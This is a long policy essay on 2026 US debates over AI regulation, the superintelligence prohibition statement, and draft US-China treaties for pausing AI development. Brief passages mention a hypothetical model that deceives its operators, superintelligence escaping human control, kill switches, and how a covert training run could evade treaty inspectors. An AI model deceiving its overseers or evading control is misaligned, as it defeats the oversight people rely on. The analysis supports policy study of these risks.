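Hawley argues for liability by treating AI as an ordinary product. He said at the September hearing that if a company recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Trump and other Republicans who want to hold back on regulation to compete with China. Product liability can appeal to conservatives because courts have long applied it to cars and drugs, and because it doesn't require an official to decide in advance what a company may build.

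His deeper complaint is about who makes the choices about AI. He wants elected politicians to make them, rather than executives in Palo Alto. His June essay opens in Festus, a Missouri town of about 14,000 people, where the council approved a $6 billion data centre over residents' objections and voters then removed every council member up for re-election. His argument does not require a pause, because if the main danger is that a few companies gain power over everyone else, binding them by law may be enough. Congressional supervision would do little to reassure someone who thinks that a superintelligence would escape everyone's control.

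Another reason for testing first, and the stated purpose of the Risk Evaluation Act, is to give Congress evidence from tests of models on which to base later decisions. On that view, it is too early to choose between licensing, nationalisation and leaving companies alone. Hawley presented the Act modestly in September, saying that the administration was already doing some tests informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

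Senator Marsha Blackburn's supporters make the case about China more directly. Daniel Colson, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, praised her draft for preparing America for superintelligence and said in the same statement that it "extends our competitive advantage". Her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) also quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who argues that rules would build the trust people need to adopt AI.

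Blackburn's draft addresses an obvious weakness of liability, which is that Chinese companies might escape it. Anyone suing a Chinese developer with no office in the United States must serve it with papers through a slow international procedure. The draft would require every foreign developer to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits before offering a product in the United States. That would make it easier to start a case, though not necessarily to collect damages from a company whose assets are all in China.

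### Too much power or too little

The sharpest criticism from supporters of fast development came in April 2026 from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacks the testing programme in Blackburn's draft, and most of its objections apply to Hawley's Act too. The Energy Department would have 90 days and no new money to set up testing that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does with companies' consent. A company that refused to hand over its weights could not release its model. The foundation sees this as an attempt to revive the idea of an "FDA for AI models", named after the federal agency that must approve new drugs before they are sold.

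Hawley's Act does not define what it means to "participate" in the programme, and the length of any delay depends on that definition. If it means answering requests and giving testers access, a company could release its model while the tests continued. If the department decided that companies must wait for the results, an office without staff or money could hold up every large American model for months. Even then, the ban would apply only to release, so successive delays need not add up. A deadline for the department would remove much of the problem, but the Act does not set one.

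The foundation's point about security should worry China hawks more, because the Act would let the department demand copies of model weights. Hackers got into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, Russian intelligence did so in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a department plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. America could lose more of its lead if a model were stolen than if its release were delayed. The Act does not require the department to ask for weights, so it could reduce the risk by testing models on the companies' own computers.

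The opposite complaint is that the department could do too little. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that Hawley's Act gives the department no authority to regulate developers, but expects the duty to supply information, backed by fines, to work as a "de facto regulatory scheme" and to grow into an active one. That seems a fair reading, since the bill orders officials to recommend licensing within a year. Until Congress acted on the recommendation, though, a company could release a model even after government testers told it that the model deceives its operators. The power to block models that fail testing, which Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026, would close that gap.

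Witnesses at the September hearing asked for more than Hawley had proposed. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations while companies are developing a model and using it internally, because an agent can do damage before any customer has access to it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. Hawley's recklessness standard would require victims to prove that the company had ignored a serious risk, which is difficult when the developer itself does not fully understand its model. Both standards apply only after the damage is done, and a company that caused a large enough disaster could not pay for it.

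Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Such an order could stop one dangerous system while every other American developer carried on, so it would reduce the American lead far less than a general pause would. If Hawley added a similar power to his Act and let officials use it before release, the foundation's comparison with drug approval would become much more accurate.

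## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, three weeks after Hawley introduced his testing bill, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck joined AI scientists, retired officials and celebrities in calling for a much stricter measure, a ban on superintelligence. Both are broadcasters on the American right. Bannon hosts the *War Room* podcast, and Beck co-founded Blaze Media. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, ran the campaign.

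### The sentence and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted before there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and be able to control it, and "strong public buy-in". The only other text in the statement is a short paragraph of context.

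Both conditions would have to hold before the ban could end. Scientists would have to agree that developers will be able to control a system nobody has built yet. Experts still disagree about whether such a system would be dangerous at all, so a consensus could take decades. Even if scientists agreed, the public could keep the ban in place. A reader commenting on thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by one of the signatories, asked whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever met such criteria. This worry is reasonable for the first condition but less convincing for the second, because strong support doesn't require unanimity. Most people showed their support for phones by buying one, but they could hardly try out a superintelligence before deciding whether to support it.

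The signatories leave most of the practical questions open. In 2023 they called on AI labs to stop and on governments to step in if the labs didn't, but the new text is addressed to nobody. "Prohibition" suggests a law, but the text doesn't specify whose law, which scientists would count towards a consensus, or whether the Chinese public would have a say as well as the American one. The signatories also differ on what they are asking for. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". Both remarks come from the launch announcement, now on the institute's website as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

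It is also unclear how anyone would recognise superintelligence. The context paragraph describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch announcement uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at programming, mathematics and strategy but was poor at following a conversation might meet the second definition but not the first. Testing a finished system would come too late to prevent its creation, so regulators would have to stop a project because of what they expected it to produce.

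| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| Trigger | None; developers should stop at once | On thezvi's reading, a project with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence |
| Signatories | More than 30,000, most prominently AI researchers and technology figures | 71,390 by July 2026, including conservative broadcasters, clergy and former security officials |

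The text does not bind China, but it changes the objection that China would catch up, because the prohibition would take effect later than the pause proposed in 2023. That pause would have started to shrink the American lead on the first day. Under the 2025 proposal, American companies could keep training better models, and keep their lead, until they came close to superintelligence. They would then have to stop at the stage when hawks like Leopold Aschenbrenner think every month could be decisive. A hawk therefore gives up very little by signing if they believe superintelligence is decades away, but a great deal if they expect it in two years.

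### The signatories

More than 15,000 people signed the call on the first day. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the total reached almost 65,000 within weeks. It has grown slowly since. The July 2026 total includes 5,000 signatures from the same petition on the campaigning site Ekō.

The scientists who signed include Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and eight Nobel laureates, among them the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the physicist Frank Wilczek. Steve Wozniak signed again, and Richard Branson joined him. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, as did the actor Stephen Fry, the singer Kate Bush, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. thezvi also quotes the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, a signatory and sitting member of Congress.

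Two of the signatories had held top American security posts. Admiral Mike Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Both jobs required thinking about rival powers. But Mullen and Rice had left them long before, and the launch announcement quotes neither, so we can't tell from their signatures how they would deal with China. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, did give a reason. He said that until developers know that such a technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed".

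At least three signatories work in China. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zeng Yi, who had also signed the 2023 letter (as Yi Zeng), told an audience in Washington in April 2026 that he and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, had joined Tegmark in signing the statement, according to a transcript in Pekingnology. Their support shows that some eminent Chinese experts share the fear of losing control, but not that Beijing would accept a ban. American critics drew a different lesson, with Fox News describing Zeng and Xue as officials linked to China's science ministry who support its preferred form of AI governance. If a Chinese signatory is close to his government, his signature might reveal more about its thinking, but hawks will trust it less.

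### Why conservatives signed

Dastin's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reported that Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The religious conservatives gave their reasons at the launch. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters, wanted the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". He called creating such machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, warned against racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote that superintelligence without safeguards could be the ultimate expression of human hubris.

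If engineers proved that they could control a superintelligence, they would have answered Kim's worry about machines "we cannot control", but someone who thinks it morally wrong to make such a being might still want the ban. The second condition gives that person a way to keep the ban in place.

Bannon talks more about jobs and power. In late 2025, as Trump was promoting AI for scientific research, Bannon called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" on his podcast, *War Room*, and said it could "crush the working class". AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*, which draws on ABC News, reports that he also predicted major Republican losses in 2026 and 2028 if Trump pressed on. By June 2026, the podcast was running episode after episode attacking AI companies for copyright theft and destroying jobs, according to Fortune (2026).

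Much of this has little to do with superintelligence. A company can replace its call centre without a machine that outperforms all humans, so a ban on such machines wouldn't stop it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Because the statement was one sentence with no policy attached, people could sign it for different reasons, but they had no programme to support together afterwards.

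### What the critics said

Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, made the sharpest early criticism. He called the statement counterproductive and argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that coordination strong enough to stop everyone would create an organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

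Krishnan's label doesn't fit the text, which doesn't restrict ordinary AI. The American Enterprise Institute made the same mistake in Ground News' *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress*, which describes the proposal as a global ban on "advanced AI". thezvi pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon. If Krishnan was right, a sensible version of the ban would stop almost nothing for years.

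Ball's point about research was better. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to a ban that lasted until scientists agreed it was safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, since he assumed the organisers had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Both reactions make sense. The conditions allow the ban to be lifted, but to meet them scientists must study how to make very powerful systems safe, and some of that work may mean building systems close to superintelligence.

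Supporters did not try to supply the missing policy. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that many of them share a goal and work out the plans later. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict. The comparison is also weak because an American ban on superintelligence would protect Americans only if every other country, including China, observed one too, whereas a country that bans child labour protects its own children whatever its neighbours do.

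The organisers and their allies gave a strategic and a moral answer on China. Tristan Harris, a signatory who campaigns on the harms of technology, said that neither side "wins" by building something it cannot control. He added that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. That is some evidence that Beijing will agree to limits, but such an agreement is a small concession for both governments and doesn't require either to give up a technology that could transform its economy. Tegmark gave the moral answer in April 2026, when he said it made "absolutely no sense" to legalise an evil for profit because of China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. That doesn't answer hawks who agree that it's an evil but expect China to do it anyway.

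The White House's view was plain before the statement appeared. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* recalled that Michael Kratsios, by then Trump's chief science official, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. David Sacks's attack on Anthropic for spreading fear was only a week old. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

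Hawks objected most loudly six months later, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to discuss the danger at the Capitol. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns, though he found them overstated, but objected to working on them with "foreign adversaries". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was any country other than the United States setting the global standard. Xue called the idea of a US-China race an "inaccurate narrative", according to Broadband Breakfast. In May Grogan (2026), a former Trump adviser, warned instead that a failure to build data centres would lead to a "truly dystopian future" under Chinese AI.

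These replies put hawks in an awkward position, because hawks say a ban is useless unless China joins it but also object when Americans talk to the Chinese experts who support one. Sobolik could answer that diplomats should do the talking, and that scholars with official ties will only repeat what Beijing wants Americans to hear. That answer would still allow for talks between governments.

### Bannon's plan to quarantine China

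Sanders's answer to the China objection was a treaty, which Bannon couldn't use. The two men spoke one after the other on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi. Bannon wanted the United States first to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, and only then to turn to regulation at home. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that the quarantine meant no chips for China, legal or smuggled, and no stealing of American technology.

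The plan assumes that China stays close behind the United States only because it uses American chips and copies American models. If so, cutting off its access to both would widen the American lead and leave room for strict rules. Dario Amodei proposed something similar in early 2025, when he wanted export controls to give safety work more time. The plan appeals to hawks because the United States could start at once, without trusting Chinese promises or inspecting Chinese data centres.

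A quarantine would slow China but not stop it. If American developers are seven months ahead when the ban stops them, and the quarantine halves China's rate of progress, China would catch up in 14 months. At a tenth of its normal rate, it would take 70 months, or nearly six years. That might be long enough to solve the safety problem, but the prohibition that Bannon signed has no time limit. Chinese companies already have models that anyone can download, and Huawei makes its own chips, though far fewer than Nvidia. To cut China's progress to a tenth, a quarantine would have to work much better than export controls have so far.

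Bannon would therefore need a second plan for when China approached superintelligence on its own. He could then accept a treaty, end the American ban or threaten to use force. His remarks at the assembly don't make clear which he would choose. A complete quarantine might make a treaty harder to reach, because American and Chinese researchers would have fewer contacts on which to build one.

### Bannon and Beck through 2026

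During 2026 Bannon's specific demands were milder than the prohibition. In January he told The Daily Signal that AI policy was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington", a remark reprinted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’ With Steve Bannon* (2026). *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) summarises a conversation on *War Room* in which a reporter from the outlet told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention. The reporter said that three of them were united against the fourth, which Marc Andreessen led and which wanted to speed up AI development. Those three coalitions could oppose Andreessen without supporting a ban.

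By April, Bannon and Beck, along with Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, had endorsed a declaration on AI. Its headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", goals that few politicians would oppose.

The following month Bannon made a more precise demand. He and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter organised by Humans First, the group Amy Kremer leads. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the letter's request for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. The signatories named bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets as the dangers. Requiring a licence to release a model is stricter than requiring published safety plans but weaker than prohibition. A company could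 still have trained a superintelligence and used it internally, which the Future of Life Institute's statement would have prohibited.

On 16 September, the day after the assembly, NPR broadcast an interview with Bannon, *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed* (Inskeep, 2026). Slowing development, like requiring approval, is less than a ban. Bannon may regard both as first steps, or he may have signed the statement mainly to show his hostility to the companies. His repeated attacks on "oligarchs" suggest that the companies concern him at least as much as the technology does.

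Beck has warned about the technology without endorsing a particular bill. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman said that humanity was "in the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence begins to advance faster than people can follow, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026) reported that Beck did not share Altman's excitement.

A month later, Beck's outlet responded coolly to the first bill in Congress that resembled the statement he had signed. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator wrote safety rules. Chapados (2026), in *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, thought it might please critics of AI but could prove "a classic case of bloated leftism". Beck didn't write the article, and a signatory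 could consistently oppose the bill, because the statement provides for the ban to be lifted and doesn't ask for a pause in anything else. Still, conservatives who like the goal may reject any large federal agency needed to enforce it.

### Did the signatures move Republicans in office?

The organisers listed seven former members of Congress from both parties among the signatories, but their announcements name no Republican who was in office at the time. No Republican joined Sanders and Casar when they announced their bill, either. In the spring, Responsible Statecraft credited Bannon with particular influence on the growing fear of AI within Trump's movement, but described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation against the danger.

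Some Republican measures that resemble responses to the statement have other origins. Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act, with its plan for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, came before the signatures. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which suggests that its campaign for a ban had not made it unacceptable to a Republican governor. But the work concerned AI companions, and consisted of training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm.

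Security hawks did not change their position either. In March, Jim Banks said that "we have to win the AI race" because China would otherwise "dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026). The White House had become more open to testing, and in May it was considering several ways to tighten its rules. But according to Axios, even the officials who favoured tests had backed away from government approval, which was Bannon's main demand.

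Bannon's warning about elections may have had more effect than his signature. By August, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), many Republicans who had been close to the AI companies were trying to prove their "anti-AI bona fides". In September Joe Allen, formerly the "transhumanism editor" of Bannon's podcast, told a hard-right crowd in Dallas that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants", according to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*. But a Republican can attack AI companies and their data centres without supporting any limit on superintelligence.

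## Designs for a pause that binds China too

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence but did not explain how one government could hold another to it. Others had been working on this problem since 2023, and by the end of 2026 they had written several draft treaties and schemes that don't need a treaty. Most of these aim to restrain China as well as the United States. A hawk who objects only to unilateral restraint could in principle accept one that binds both countries. The hard part is whether each country could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

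### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed design is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with notes on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025, a month after the statement. MIRI argues that building superintelligence with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Like the hawks, Scher and colleagues see little benefit in America pausing alone, because they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

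The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members would sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to one another. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The halt would begin when the agreement took effect, without waiting for a sign of danger. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign it immediately, so they propose steps towards it. The two countries would first promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, then warn each other of large training runs, and then test inspection methods together before accepting any limits.

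The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test for that safely, so the rules limit the number of operations that developers use in training, which inspectors can estimate:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the plan in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
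- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model, although officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models, so that companies can't evade the ban by improving them. People could keep using these models as they are.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Josh Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act would apply only from 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before it is trained, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

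Hawks would have to give up a lot under this plan. American companies could keep running models that are better than China's, but they could not build on that advantage, and Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the American lead. A company in Ohio that wanted to train a modest model might also need a Chinese official's approval. American officials would gain the same power over companies in Shanghai, which they don't have now, but few security hawks would readily accept that exchange.

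To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips. The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so Scher and colleagues think it fairly safe to leave smaller owners alone. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all chips above the threshold.

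Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would monitor the declared data centres through tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large one. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

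A country that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, the loss of its chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on the facilities involved. They could also do this to a country outside the agreement, and the other members would promise not to treat it as aggression. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and accept that it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

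The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest relaxing it once researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. They think this could take decades.

### A secret training run

Suppose China hides 1,000 H100s in an ordinary commercial building before signing, then tries to train a model just above the limit. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could do this, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at half their top speed. The times in the column for 10²⁶ operations are Scher and colleagues' times multiplied by 100.

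| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | When Scher and colleagues expect to have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The hidden cluster would need 12 days. Most of the methods for finding it in that time, such as chip reporting, raids and stings, depend on the Chinese government, which in this case is the one cheating and would not use them against itself. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and rely on foreign intelligence, sales records and informers to make up for it.

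Sales records might show that chips were missing, but not where they were. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. The 1,000 chips in this example would be a tiny part of that million.

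Satellites probably wouldn't find the building either. A data centre this size uses about one megawatt and can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. In one test, an automated system for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts and missed all four below. Electricity records would help only if China shared them, and a steady one-megawatt load isn't unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal a cluster under the sea.

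Washington would most likely learn of a violation from an informer, since somebody has to install the chips, maintain the cooling and run the training. The draft treaty would protect informers and offer them and their families asylum abroad. But 1,000 chips don't need a large staff, and people in an authoritarian state have good reason to doubt that a treaty will protect them.

If an informer did come forward, Washington would raise the matter with Beijing, which would have five days to explain itself. Washington could then ask for a "challenge inspection", a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Even with full cooperation, this would take about half as long as the training run. China could also block the inspection, because it sits on the Executive Council, which has to approve each one by consensus. It could object to individual inspectors too.

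This is the draft's worst flaw. A refusal would leave the United States to choose between sanctions and an attack on a nuclear power over a building that no inspector had entered. The flaw seems fixable, though. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member may request a visit to any site in another member's territory. The Council could let an inspection go ahead unless both countries voted against it.

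China could try to use a declared data centre instead, but this would be harder to get away with. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring there to work, since inspectors can have the power cut as a last resort. But they did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The secret model would probably not be dangerous at first, because it would be weaker than models that anyone could download in 2025. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the hidden cluster more than three years. Ten thousand chips could finish in four months, but they would draw ten megawatts and normally need cooling towers that satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten still can't rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. The draft is therefore better at detecting large projects than small ones, which is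 the right priority as long as only large ones are dangerous.

Better algorithms would change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third of the previous year's figure each year. After four years at that rate, the 1,000 hidden chips could match the result of a 10²⁶-operation training run today in about two weeks. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on more efficient AI chips.

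A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. The top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But Scher and colleagues admit that a search for a new approach might need only a few people with ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for better ways to check such bans, and warns that publishing these methods could help people evade them.

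The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could contribute much to AI research. A year later, according to Dario Amodei, AI was driving much faster progress at the frontier. If he is right, a ban on training new models would still leave models that are very good at AI research running in every declared data centre. Scher and colleagues had warned that once such models existed, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used them for, which would be more intrusive and possibly unworkable. An agreement signed in 2027 would need much stricter rules than the 2025 draft.

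### Would China sign and cheat?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, told Semafor that its members were "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029 and let AI advance under supervision until 2035, when it matches top human experts. They then pause for five years. To deter cheating, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and each country can see the other's research. Each could also destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed, for instance with built-in kill switches.

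The hawks' main reply to all such plans is that China would sign and then cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner had dismissed a treaty on similar grounds. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argued further that slowing America "could be a goal in itself", so Beijing would gain by signing even if its secret project failed. The designers answer that they assume bad faith from the start. Scher and colleagues expect each government to believe that the other is hiding chips, so they want inspectors to look for existing chips as well as track new ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. That is reassuring if getting caught has serious consequences, but a 10% risk is a lot for Washington to accept if the winner gains permanent dominance.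 The reader also has a point, since China is short of chips and may have less to lose from a freeze than America does. But the same shortage gives Beijing a reason to keep the deal going, and therefore to avoid cheating, since getting caught would be the surest way to wreck it.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a government has broken its word, but can't give it a reason to keep its word as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Both sides would also have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and each other's original declarations, and some of the equipment does not exist yet. Nuclear treaties have had the same trouble. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 with no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of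 breaking it. The treaty had still lasted more than 30 years, which would be long enough for most proposed pauses.

### How long a pause could hold

An AI pause might come under strain much sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of two rival countries whose data centres keep growing while training is paused. In the model, a country that cheats late in the pause therefore has more computing power than one that cheats early, so it more quickly reaches the frontier where training stopped, and its rival has less time to respond.

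In Gan's example, the trailing country starts six months behind. If the leader halts, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. As this warning time shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. The agreement lasts 25.5 months if the two countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the first day.

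All of these are well short of Plan A's five years. The figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, and on compute doubling every six months, so they are a poor guide to an actual date. But the mechanism is plausible, and the MIRI draft partly addresses it. The Executive Council could cap chip production, but only with China's consent, and the ban on designing better chips would also slow the growth of compute.

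Gan's model also applies to a pause by America alone. In his example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader. The follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its six-month lead would suggest. The 81% comes from fitting the model to an assumed catch-up time, not from measuring Chinese companies.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such a deal should end. He surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified when the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. Unlike the MIRI draft, this would give governments a definite first term, but it would postpone the hardest decision.

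Finke would also let a country leave with four months' notice instead of the 12 in the MIRI draft. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, and he wants members to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. American hawks might welcome a quicker exit, but China would have it too. The longer notice gives inspectors time to remove the departing country's chips, but Finke assumes that nobody could force a great power to give them up, which seems realistic.

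### Treaties that stop less

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let most development continue. The proposal comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind Koopmanschap and Barten's work, and would again need both the United States and China. The treaty would cover military and civilian models above a compute threshold that government AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes would test each model at intervals during development, and independent auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to pause that model's development.

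This pause would take effect only if a test showed signs of danger, so nobody would have to give up anything before then. Verification would use many of the same tools as the MIRI draft, including chip records, satellites and inspections. Companies that rent out computing power would also have to verify who their customers are and report how much those customers use. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states and do not specify sanctions for cheating or an end date for the treaty.

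The treaty's weak point is its tests, which Britain's own institute has said can't certify a system as safe. Companies and governments won't show foreigners a model's inner workings, so each institute may be able to test thoroughly only the models built in its own country, and the institutes would have to accept one another's results. In early 2025 Scholefield and colleagues listed institutes in seven jurisdictions, none of them in China. A hawk could also fairly object that each pause covers a single model. If an American institute stopped an American model while a Chinese institute passed its Chinese rival, the treaty could hold back the United States while China went on.

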